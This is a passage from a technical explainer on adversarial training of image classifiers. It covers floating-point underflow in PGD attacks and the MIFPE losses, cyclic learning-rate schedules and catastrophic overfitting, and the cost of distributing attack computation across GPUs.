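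A logit gap of 10 is safe in FP32 but can cause underflow in FP16. If one wrong class gets nearly all the remaining probability, $1-p_y$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Averaging over 512 images divides this by 512, to about $9 \times 10^{-8}$, which stays above zero in FP16. With 2,048 images it falls to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which rounds to zero.

Yu and Xu's remedy is a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It rescales the logits before computing the cross-entropy:

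$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right)$$

The program treats $\Delta$ as a constant when it computes gradients. After rescaling, the gap between the two largest logits is always $T$. Yu and Xu chose $T = 1$ because the relative error of the gradient was smallest near that value in their experiments.

In otherwise identical 100-step PGD attacks at a radius of 8/255, MIFPE gave a lower measured robust accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy on all 19 CIFAR-10 models tested. The difference was 39 percentage points for neural level sets and between 0.9 and 7.6 points for the other models. MIFPE's rescaling adds almost no computation to each step.

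Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed value of $T$ with one that they derived from theory. They assumed that the rounding error has a fixed upper bound, so the relative error is smallest when the gradient is largest. With logits multiplied by $c = t/\Delta$, the main part of the gradient for a correctly classified image is proportional to $c(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the largest probability after rescaling. Setting its derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives

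$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, Q\,(Q-1)}{-R}, \qquad Q = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\max})}, \qquad R = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\max})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{\max})}$$

$Q$ and $R$ depend on $t$ through $c$, so the formula defines $t^*$ only implicitly. With two classes, it simplifies to $t^* = 1 + e^{-t^*}$, whose solution is about 1.28, close to the value that Yu and Xu had found by experiment. The new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes $t^*$ before every attack step because the logits change as the image does. Once an image is misclassified, T-MIFPE instead makes $t^*$ as large as possible without causing underflow, but never less than 1.

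The table shows robust accuracy in percent for five models. The first three attack columns show results for 100-step PGD attacks with different losses, while AutoAttack uses at least 4,900 steps.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| Wong and colleagues' FGSM model, CIFAR-10 | 83.34 | 45.75 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
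| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| MMA training, CIFAR-10 | 83.28 | 47.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 62.56 | 32.16 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

T-MIFPE improved little on MIFPE. It lowered robust accuracy 0 to 0.19 points further than MIFPE did across 15 CIFAR-10 models, and it was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed and tested only untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. For the model from MMA training, which adapts the perturbation radius to each image, robust accuracy was more than seven points higher under all three PGD attacks than under AutoAttack.

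### Is rounding really the cause?

MIFPE makes PGD stronger, but rounding errors probably explain only part of the gain. If rounding were the main problem, more precise arithmetic should also strengthen the attack. Yu and Xu repeated their tests on the TRADES model in half, single and double precision, and the robust accuracy under PGD hardly changed. They concluded that higher precision is not a practical solution, but the result also suggests that rounding errors did little to weaken PGD.

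Rescaling the logits also changes the attack in exact arithmetic. The gradient combines directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by the softmax. Suppose the closest wrong class has a logit 5 below the top one and another has a logit 8 below. Ordinary cross-entropy gives the second class 5% of the weight of the first. MIFPE divides the logits by 5, which raises this to 55% and changes the attack's direction. For models with very small logits, MIFPE instead concentrates the attack on the closest classes. The hypersphere-embedding model had logit gaps far too small for underflow, yet MIFPE lowered its robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%.

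The 2025 analysis also assumes a fixed error bound, which is doubtful. Yu and colleagues use $2^{-23}$ for FP32, the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number. Floating-point gaps shrink as the numbers get smaller, and near $10^{-5}$ the gap is about $10^{-12}$. A fixed bound suits calculations that subtract a probability from 1, where small results carry the rounding error of a number close to 1, but it is too large for most of the backward pass.

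Neural level sets is the clearest case of true underflow. Its gaps far exceeded the single-precision limit, and its robust accuracy under ordinary PGD was almost as high as its clean accuracy.

### Consequences for training and testing

In training, underflow mainly affects images that the model already classifies with great confidence. PGD leaves such an image at its starting point, so the model trains on the original or a randomly perturbed copy. Adversarially trained models tend to be less confident than ordinary ones, which may be why Wong and colleagues could train on CIFAR-10 in FP16 without loss scaling. If the attack averages its loss over the batch, underflow becomes more likely as the number of images per GPU grows. Summing the loss removes this effect, but an extremely confident model may need further scaling or BF16.

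In testing, underflow makes a model look more robust than it is. FP32 is practical here because evaluators attack each test image only once. They can also check what share of the gradient entries are zero, and repeat the attack with one image at a time or with rescaled logits. If robust accuracy then drops sharply, the first attack was too weak.

AutoAttack has some protection built in. One of its attacks uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed to ignore the scale of the logits. Its basic form is

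$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Doubling all the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the loss stays the same. DLR alone is not always stronger than cross-entropy. In Yu and Xu's tests, Wong and colleagues' FGSM model had a robust accuracy of 46.89% with DLR and 45.75% with cross-entropy.

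Inexact arithmetic can also make a network seem more robust. *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022) replaced the exact multipliers in a network's hardware design with approximate ones that make frequent errors. Attackers with full access to the model then needed much larger perturbations to fool it. Because the errors change abruptly with the inputs, gradients are a poor guide for attacks, so failed gradient attacks alone would not prove that the network had become more robust.

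Underflow can also distort comparisons between batch sizes. If each GPU computes its attacks in FP16 with an averaged loss, a larger batch may weaken the attacks as well as reduce the number of weight updates, and either could cause a drop in robustness. Researchers can separate the two effects by summing the attack loss instead of averaging it, or by raising the loss scale in proportion to the number of images on each GPU.

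## What does a cyclic learning rate save, and when does it fail?

A cyclic learning rate can bring a network to moderate robustness in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. For the highest possible robustness, abrupt cuts in the learning rate have usually worked better. Cyclic schedules also perform poorly with very large batches. In one-step training, a method that stays robust through a short cycle may lose all its robustness in a longer run.

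### How the schedule works

In 2020, adversarial training commonly used piecewise decay, which keeps the learning rate constant for long stretches and cuts it abruptly in between. A typical run lasted 200 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. A cyclic schedule instead raises the rate linearly from zero to a peak $\lambda$ and lowers it back to zero. In a run of $N$ epochs, the rate after $t$ epochs is

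$$\eta(t) = \lambda\left(1 - \left|\frac{2t}{N} - 1\right|\right)$$

With $N = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the rate reaches 0.2 after 15 epochs and falls back to 0.1 after 22.5. Small steps at the start keep the untrained network stable, large steps in the middle make fast progress, and shrinking steps at the end let the weights settle.

Leslie Smith introduced cyclic learning rates in 2017 to speed up training and reduce tuning. In 2018, Smith and Nicholay Topin described how a single cycle with a high peak learning rate could greatly reduce the number of epochs needed. Some of the best entries in DAWNBench, a contest to train ordinary classifiers quickly and cheaply, relied on such schedules. Wong and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial training.

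They chose the peak learning rate $\lambda$ using Smith and Topin's recommended test, which raises $\lambda$ as far as possible without making the training loss diverge. This gave 0.2 for FGSM and PGD and 0.04 for "free" training. To find the shortest usable run, they then trained each method three times at each of many run lengths $N$. Each length needs its own runs because stopping a long cycle early leaves the learning rate too high. The published training times cover only the final run, not this search.

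### Time to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows the shortest runs that reached 45% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255. It also includes runs of the original code for two of the methods, which Wong and colleagues timed on the same graphics card. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. Multiplying the epochs by the forward-backward passes per update gives the total number of passes over the training set.

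| Method | Epochs | Passes per update | Total passes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, cyclic | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.49 |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch, cyclic | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.44 |
| FGSM, cyclic | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.34 |
| PGD, 7 steps, original code | 205 | 8 | 1,640 | 4,965.71 |
| "Free", original code | 205 | 1 | 205 | 674.39 |

PGD and "free" training took almost the same time because both needed 80 passes. "Free" training uses each batch eight times in a row, so its 80 epochs go through the dataset only ten times, the same as PGD.

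The 284-fold speedup for PGD comes from running 20.5 times fewer epochs and spending 13.9 times less time on each. Only the reduction in epochs can come from the schedule, since the shorter time per epoch reflects half precision and a different network and code. For "free" training, the number of epochs fell by a factor of only 2.6.

Even the factor of 20.5 probably exaggerates the benefit of the schedule. The original code ran for a fixed 205 epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original experiment with piecewise decay and found that robustness peaked shortly after epoch 100. Stopping there would have halved the original training time.

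The 45% target also favours FGSM, which reached only 46.06% when trained for 30 epochs instead of 15. Seven-step PGD reached 50.69% with 40 epochs, in 68.8 minutes. A lab that needs 45% can save time with FGSM, but one that needs 50% would have to use PGD or a more complex one-step method.

### Smaller images first

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues borrowed another DAWNBench technique, progressive resizing, which starts training with large batches of small images and moves on to smaller batches of larger ones. The compute a convolutional network needs to process an image grows roughly with the number of pixels, so the early epochs take less compute, and the network can learn coarse shapes before it sees fine detail.

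In the three-phase FGSM run, the learning rate was ten times lower in the second and third phases. An epoch in the last phase took 4.8 times as long as one in the first. At the pace of the last phase, all 15 epochs would have taken 24 hours instead of 12, so resizing roughly halved the training time, assuming that training on full images would also have needed 15 epochs. The paper doesn't include an FGSM run that used full images throughout, so the effect of resizing on robustness is unknown.

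The cyclic schedule, resizing and the other DAWNBench changes did not transfer well to "free" training. At a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, standard "free" training reached 31.08% robust accuracy after 92 epochs. With the changes, "free" training reached about 22% after 15 epochs and 27% to 28% after 30. Those 30 epochs took about as much compute as the 15-epoch FGSM run, which reached 30.18%. Wong and colleagues had not tuned the changes for "free" training and warned against concluding that the two are incompatible.

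### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, over just an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues found that this depends on the attack's starting point and step size, the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs.

Their explanation was that the training examples lacked variety. FGSM from a zero start changes almost every pixel value by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network might learn to resist only those changes. A random start produces changes between those two values.

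Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by modifying ten-step PGD so that it too produced only changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The resulting models reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD, so variety in the size of the changes was not essential.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Part of the FGSM step cancels the random change or goes beyond the permitted radius, where clipping removes it. For step size $\alpha$ and an image with $d$ values, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

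$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the typical change per pixel value. The table lists this change next to the robust accuracies that Wong and colleagues measured after 30 epochs at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Start | Step size | Typical change per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
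| Zero | 8/255 | 8.0/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8.0/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both failures occur at the full length of 8/255. A step of 16/255 can move any starting point to the edge of the permitted range, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained using plain FGSM, without a random start, and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, this reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

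Length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation. It finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient stays the same throughout the permitted range, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

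An alignment of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and an alignment near 0 means they are almost unrelated. In a plain FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become so curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer found harmful changes.

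With a random start, this failure still occurs, but at a larger radius. In 30-epoch runs, the random start raised the largest radius at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. "Free" training and two-step PGD also failed, at larger radii.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even in runs of 200 epochs, but it made training about three times slower than FGSM because it requires differentiating through the gradient. Other researchers adjust the attack instead. Teymourian and colleagues describe one method that sets a separate step size for each image, based on how similar the random starting noise is to the gradient.

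### Short runs can hide the problem

FGSM training with a random start and a step of 10/255 worked in the 30-epoch cyclic runs. When Rice and colleagues used the same step size with piecewise decay and trained until convergence, training eventually collapsed, and they had to reduce the step to 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a cyclic schedule can act as "implicit early stopping". Some of its apparent stability may come from ending training before the collapse.

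Deliberate early stopping also works, but it lowers clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues proposed attacking one training batch with five-step PGD after each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. This recovered 38.86% robust accuracy for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training had ended so early.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse at a finer scale by saving the weights as often as every 25 batches. Plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 failed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs, and the main drop took about 75 batches. Over 100 batches, ten-step PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only consistent warning was that the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks began to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier.

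A check with a weak attack can miss the failure. In Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Pan did not test the five-step check, but ten steps would be safer.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, in which each new update counts for 0.05%. The averaged model's robust accuracy stayed at 44% to 46% while that of the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore provided almost no signal for restoring robustness.

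This suggested a repair that takes little compute, which is replacing the current weights with the averaged weights when robust accuracy on held-out images drops. Pan combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The repair reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and AutoAttack accuracy with it averaged 50.45% over four runs. It doesn't work for plain FGSM, because the average eventually drifts towards the collapsed weights too.

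The results of longer cyclic runs depend heavily on the one-step method. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods with the same network and a 100-epoch one-cycle schedule, three times each. They kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
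|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| FGSM with larger random noise (N-FGSM) | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| Nuclear-norm training (NuAT) | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs across a whole batch, came within 0.4 points of PGD and took 42% as long. GradAlign saved only a fifth of the time. FGSM with a random start varied far more between runs than the other methods in the table, so one successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is reliable. Pan and Yao used the same schedule throughout, so their results don't show which of these methods would do better under piecewise decay.

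### Robust overfitting and the choice of schedule

PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly, which Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training keeps improving robustness on the training images but reduces it on new ones. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

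A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, which shows up only on images that the model has not trained on. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 held-out images were enough to choose a good stopping point. They regard the two problems as separate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion agree, because GradAlign stopped the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes a partly shared mechanism, in which networks lose features that several classes have in common. This loss accompanies both problems, but that doesn't establish that it causes either.

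Rice and colleagues compared five schedules for PGD training on CIFAR-10, including piecewise decay, cosine decay and a 200-epoch cycle. All five led to robust overfitting, and piecewise decay produced the best checkpoint. Its first abrupt cut in the learning rate made robustness jump before overfitting set in. With smoother schedules, overfitting began while the learning rate was still falling, so robustness peaked at a lower level. Lengthening the cycle to 300 epochs made the results worse.

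A cyclic learning rate can avoid robust overfitting if the cycle is the right length. FGSM training with a 50-epoch cycle ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint from 200 epochs of piecewise decay (46.3%). Shorter cycles left the model undertrained, and longer ones led to robust overfitting.

For PGD training, the short cycle seems to reduce robustness slightly. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint with piecewise decay reached 53.3% robust accuracy, compared with 50.69% for Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch cycle on the same type of network. The real gap is probably smaller than 2.6 points, because Rice and colleagues tested with a weaker attack and trained with ten attack steps instead of seven.

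*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports a more controlled comparison of schedules on a larger network, though without a cyclic schedule. The multistep schedule, a form of piecewise decay, divides the learning rate by ten halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through. The cosine and exponential schedules lower it gradually. All the results in the table are for CIFAR-10 without extra training data and use the checkpoint that performed best on held-out images.

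| Schedule | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep | 50 | 78.83% | 47.25% |
| Multistep | 100 | 84.30% | 49.89% |
| Multistep | 200 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Multistep | 400 | 83.11% | 50.16% |
| Cosine | 200 | 83.90% | 47.49% |
| Exponential | 200 | 83.39% | 47.73% |

At 200 epochs, the multistep schedule was more than three points ahead of both gradual ones. Its 50-epoch run nearly matched their robust accuracy in a quarter of the time, though with lower clean accuracy, so a short run doesn't require a smooth schedule. Cutting the multistep run from 200 to 100 epochs saved time without any new technique and lost only 0.9 points.

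The advantage of abrupt learning-rate cuts shrinks with more data. With 500,000 additional images, multistep reached 58.41% and cosine 57.87%. In a larger network that also used weight averaging, cosine was 0.24 points ahead. Gowal and colleagues therefore left open whether better schedules exist for other networks and attacks.

### Too few updates at large batch sizes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, gave up the cyclic schedule when they spread training over many machines. In their tests of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, the cyclic schedule gave much worse clean and robust accuracy with large batches than with small ones. They attribute this to larger batches leaving too few updates to carry out the cycle when the number of epochs is fixed.

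The arithmetic for a 15-epoch run on CIFAR-10 illustrates the problem:

| Batch size | Updates per epoch | Updates in 15 epochs | Updates before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 391 | 5,865 | about 2,930 |
| 2,048 | 25 | 375 | about 190 |

With the same peak, the learning rate has to rise about 16 times faster per update. The sum of the learning rates over the run, a rough measure of how far the weights can move, is also 16 times smaller. Raising the peak could make up for this, but the test for choosing $\lambda$ already sets the peak close to where training diverges. Larger batches give less noisy gradients and may tolerate a higher peak, though not necessarily one 16 times as high. Adding epochs would restore the missing updates but lose part of the time saved.

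Zhang and colleagues switched to piecewise decay with early stopping. On ImageNet, they trained for 30 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 20, 25 and 28. This keeps the rate high for two thirds of the run, while a cyclic schedule stays above half its peak for only half the run.

Their explanation is plausible for CIFAR-10 but less certain for ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 30 epochs at their batch size of 3,072 provide about 12,500 updates, roughly twice as many as in Wong and colleagues' successful 15-epoch CIFAR-10 run, though ImageNet is harder and may need more. Larger batches also reduce the number of updates under piecewise decay, but Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test covered only the cyclic schedule. Running both schedules at each batch size, with the peak learning rate retuned each time, would separate the effect of the schedule from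 that of the batch size.

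## How is the attack computation divided among many machines?

Each machine computes the attack on its own share of the batch, and the machines communicate only once per update, to average their weight gradients. Extra attack steps add computation but no communication, so PGD training scales to many machines more efficiently than FGSM training or ordinary training. With six times as many GPUs, Zhang and colleagues made PGD training on ImageNet 3.1 times faster and FGSM training only 1.4 times faster.

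### One distributed step

With $M$ machines and a batch of $B$ examples, one update goes as follows:

1. Every machine holds the same weights and draws $B/M$ examples from its own part of the dataset.
2. It runs all $K$ attack steps on those examples. An attack needs only the example, its label and the local copy of the weights, so the machine sends and receives nothing.
3. It runs one more pass on the perturbed examples and computes a weight gradient $g^{(i)}$.
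4. The machines join an all-reduce, which gives each of them the average $\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g^{(i)}$.
5. Each machine updates its own copy of the weights with $\hat g$.

The weights are sent between machines only at the start of training. According to PyTorch's documentation, its standard tool for distributed training then averages the gradients across machines and relies on each one making the same update. The perturbations are never sent, because each machine trains on the examples it attacked.

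Machines commonly average their gradients in one of two ways. In a ring all-reduce, each machine passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes them on. Each machine sends a little less than twice the gradient's size in data, however many machines there are. With a parameter server, all machines send their gradients to a central machine, which averages them and sends back the result. Zhang and colleagues used a ring for most of their experiments.

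### Why more attack steps make distribution more efficient

Let $t_1$ be the time one machine needs for a single pass over the whole batch, and $c$ the time for the all-reduce. One update then takes about

$$T = \frac{(K+1)\,t_1}{M} + c$$

and the speedup over a single machine is

$$\frac{(K+1)\,t_1}{T} = \frac{M}{1 + \dfrac{M c}{(K+1)\,t_1}}$$

The ideal speedup is $M$. The fraction in the denominator is the ratio of communication time to computing time, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. If the all-reduce takes as long as one pass over a machine's share of the batch, ordinary training spends half its time on communication, FGSM training a third, ten-step PGD a twelfth and thirty-step PGD 1/32.

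The model ignores differences between machines, although all of them have to wait for the slowest. It also assumes that communication and computation don't overlap, but many programs start exchanging the gradients of the last layers before the backward pass has reached the first ones. This can overlap part of $c$ with computation, but only during the final backward pass, since the attack steps produce no weight gradients that need to be sent.

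Other work that a machine can do alone has the same effect as extra attack steps. Zhang and colleagues also trained smoothed classifiers, which classify many noisy copies of an image and take a majority vote. The answer provably stays the same under any perturbation smaller than a certain radius. Training uses several noisy copies of each image, and distributing the work let them raise the number from 2 to 20. The share of CIFAR-10 test images with a correct and provably stable answer rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points at every radius where it was above zero.

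### Thirty attack steps on 128 GPUs

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Xie, Wu and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on 128 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each GPU processed 32 images per update, for a total batch size of 4,096. The attack took 30 steps of size 1 within a radius of 16, on a scale of 256 brightness levels, so each update needed 31 passes. Training lasted 110 epochs.

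| Network | Hours on 128 GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | about 38 | about 4,900 |
| ResNet-152 | about 52 | about 6,700 |

On a single GPU, 6,700 hours would be about nine months.

In the paper's best-known result, a ResNet-152 with four added denoising blocks reached 42.6% accuracy under a PGD attack with 2,000 steps. These blocks average each network feature with similar features elsewhere in the image. The plain ResNet-152 reached 39.2% under the same attack. The training times in the table are for the plain networks, so the denoising model probably took somewhat longer than 52 hours.

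These accuracies are not comparable with most others on ImageNet. The radius is four times the 4/255 that Wong and colleagues used, but the attack is easier to resist because it pushes each image towards one randomly chosen class instead of whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps, and for the denoising model it fell from 55.7% with 10 steps to 45.5% with 100.

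Xie and colleagues published no communication times, but the model suggests that communication took only a small share of the training time. An epoch at their batch size has about 313 updates, so the ResNet-152 run made about 34,000 updates at 5.4 seconds each. Even a one-second all-reduce would have taken less than a fifth of the time for each update. In ordinary training, with one pass per update instead of 31, the same all-reduce would have taken more than four fifths of the time for each update.

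### Timings on 6 and 36 GPUs

Zhang and colleagues measured the other end of the range, with few attack steps and a slow network. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs using four-step PGD, first on one computer with six V100s and then on six such computers connected by 1-gigabit-per-second Ethernet. Each computer processed 512 images per update, so the batch size rose from 512 to 3,072, which required a different optimizer to limit the loss of accuracy.

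| Attack | GPUs | Communication, seconds per epoch | Total, seconds per epoch | Hours for 30 epochs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6 | none between computers | 6,022 | 50.2 | 301 |
| PGD | 36 | 898 | 1,960 | 16.3 | 588 |
| FGSM | 6 | none between computers | 1,544 | 12.9 | 77 |
| FGSM | 36 | 859 | 1,109 | 9.2 | 333 |

Without communication, PGD would have been 5.7 times faster on 36 GPUs, close to the ideal factor of six. The same calculation gives 6.2 for FGSM, slightly more than the ideal, so the separate communication and computing times can't be exact. Communication took about the same time for both attacks, as expected, but it made up 46% of each epoch's time for PGD and 77% for FGSM.

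Distribution increased total GPU-hours in both cases. PGD training used almost twice as many but finished 34 hours sooner, while FGSM training used more than four times as many and finished less than four hours sooner. FGSM on six GPUs finished before PGD on 36, though with lower clean accuracy.

The time model also works for a whole epoch if $t_1$ is the time for one pass over the dataset and $c$ is the communication time per epoch. With six computers, it predicts 1,902 seconds for PGD and 1,116 for FGSM, within 3% of the measured times. The next table uses the PGD timings, at 1,204 seconds per pass on one computer, to estimate the speedup from six computers with other numbers of attack steps.

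| Attack steps | Share of time spent on communication | Speedup, 1-gigabit network | Speedup, fast network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 82% | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 69% | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 47% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 29% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 13% | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The last column assumes 15 seconds of communication per epoch, which Zhang and colleagues measured on a cluster with InfiniBand, a type of network built for high-performance computing. The cluster again had six computers with six V100s each. They published no total training times for it, but if computing had taken as long as before, an epoch would have lasted about 1,080 seconds for PGD and 265 for FGSM. The 30-epoch runs would then have used about 323 and 80 GPU-hours, only slightly more than on one computer. Most of the waste therefore came from the slow network, not from adversarial training itself.

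#### Was the FGSM baseline comparable?

The FGSM runs were faster than expected from their number of passes. Four-step PGD needs five passes per update and FGSM needs two, so PGD should take 2.5 times as long, but on six GPUs it took 3.9 times as long. Wong and colleagues' original FGSM recipe for ImageNet used mixed precision and, in the early epochs, smaller images. Either could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues cite that recipe for their FGSM baseline but mention neither technique.

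The gap between the attacks was similar on 36 GPUs, where, without communication, PGD took 4.2 times as long as FGSM. Whatever caused the gap probably affected both FGSM runs, so the comparison between 6 and 36 GPUs still holds for each attack. Comparing PGD with FGSM is less reliable, because the speedup for FGSM would have been about 1.9 instead of 1.4 if an FGSM pass had taken as long as a PGD pass.

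The PGD code was probably also slow. Each pass over ImageNet took about 2.0 GPU-hours on one computer. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 run also took about 2.0 GPU-hours per pass, including communication, although a ResNet-152 needs nearly three times as much arithmetic as a ResNet-50. Slow code makes distribution look more efficient because it increases computing time without changing communication time. If the computation had been three times as fast, six computers on the same network would have been only about 1.6 times as fast as one.

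### Mistakes that waste time

Step 2 requires no communication in principle, but standard software can add some. In PyTorch, the programmer puts the model in a wrapper that starts an all-reduce whenever a backward pass computes weight gradients. The wrapper can't tell an attack step from a training step. If the attack runs through it in the usual way, the machines average their weight gradients $K+1$ times per update and throw away all but the last result. The time per update becomes

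$$T = (K+1)\left(\frac{t_1}{M} + c\right)$$

and the advantage of having many attack steps disappears. With Zhang and colleagues' PGD timings, an epoch on six computers would take about 5,500 seconds, hardly less than the 6,022 seconds on one.

One remedy is PyTorch's `no_sync` setting, which turns off the all-reduce. The forward pass has to run inside it, not just the backward pass, as an example in the forum thread *DistributedDataParallel.no_sync with multiple forwards* illustrates. Another is to run the attack on the underlying model and use the wrapper only for the final pass. If the final pass bypasses the wrapper too, no all-reduce takes place and the copies diverge, possibly without any error message.

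Many programs also compute weight gradients during the attack and discard them. Skipping them saves a third of the work in each attack step, by the operation counts given earlier for language models. That would cut the computation for a whole update by 27% with four attack steps and 32% with thirty. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad` function can return the input gradient alone. According to PyTorch's documentation, the distributed wrapper doesn't work with this function, which is another reason to attack the underlying model directly.

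Weight gradients computed during the attack can make the weight update wrong as well as delay it. PyTorch adds new gradients to any it has already stored, so the update will include the attack's weight gradients unless the program clears them before the final pass.

#### Batch normalization

Batch normalization layers normally use the mean and variance of one machine's images, so the same image can give slightly different activations, and a slightly different attack, on another machine. The layers also keep running averages of these statistics for use in testing, and each machine has its own averages unless the program synchronizes them.

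By default, PyTorch copies the running averages from machine 0 to all the others at every iteration. All the machines then have the same averages, but these reflect only the images that machine 0 processed. In PyTorch's source code, the transfer is part of the forward pass, so attack steps that run through the wrapper can trigger it too. Each transfer is small, about 53,000 numbers for a ResNet-50 compared with 25.6 million in its gradient, but it makes the machines wait for one another.

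The attack can also distort the running averages. If the layers stay in training mode, every forward pass updates the averages, and $K$ of every $K+1$ updates come from images that the attack hasn't finished changing. Switching the layers to test mode during the attack avoids this, but the attack then targets a slightly different function from the one used in the final training pass.

Synchronized batch normalization computes the mean and variance over the images on all machines. This removes the differences between machines but brings communication back into the attack. A ResNet-50 has 53 of these layers, and each exchanges statistics in both the forward and the backward pass. Four attack steps and the training step therefore require about 530 small exchanges per update. A simpler approach is to give each machine enough images for stable statistics, which limits how far a batch can be divided.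 Zhang and colleagues had about 85 images per GPU, while Xie and colleagues had 32.

### Sending smaller gradients

On a slow network, compressing the gradient may seem an obvious way to save time. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that rounds each gradient entry $g_i$ to one of a limited number of levels:

$$Q(g_i) = \|g\|_2 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \cdot \xi_i$$

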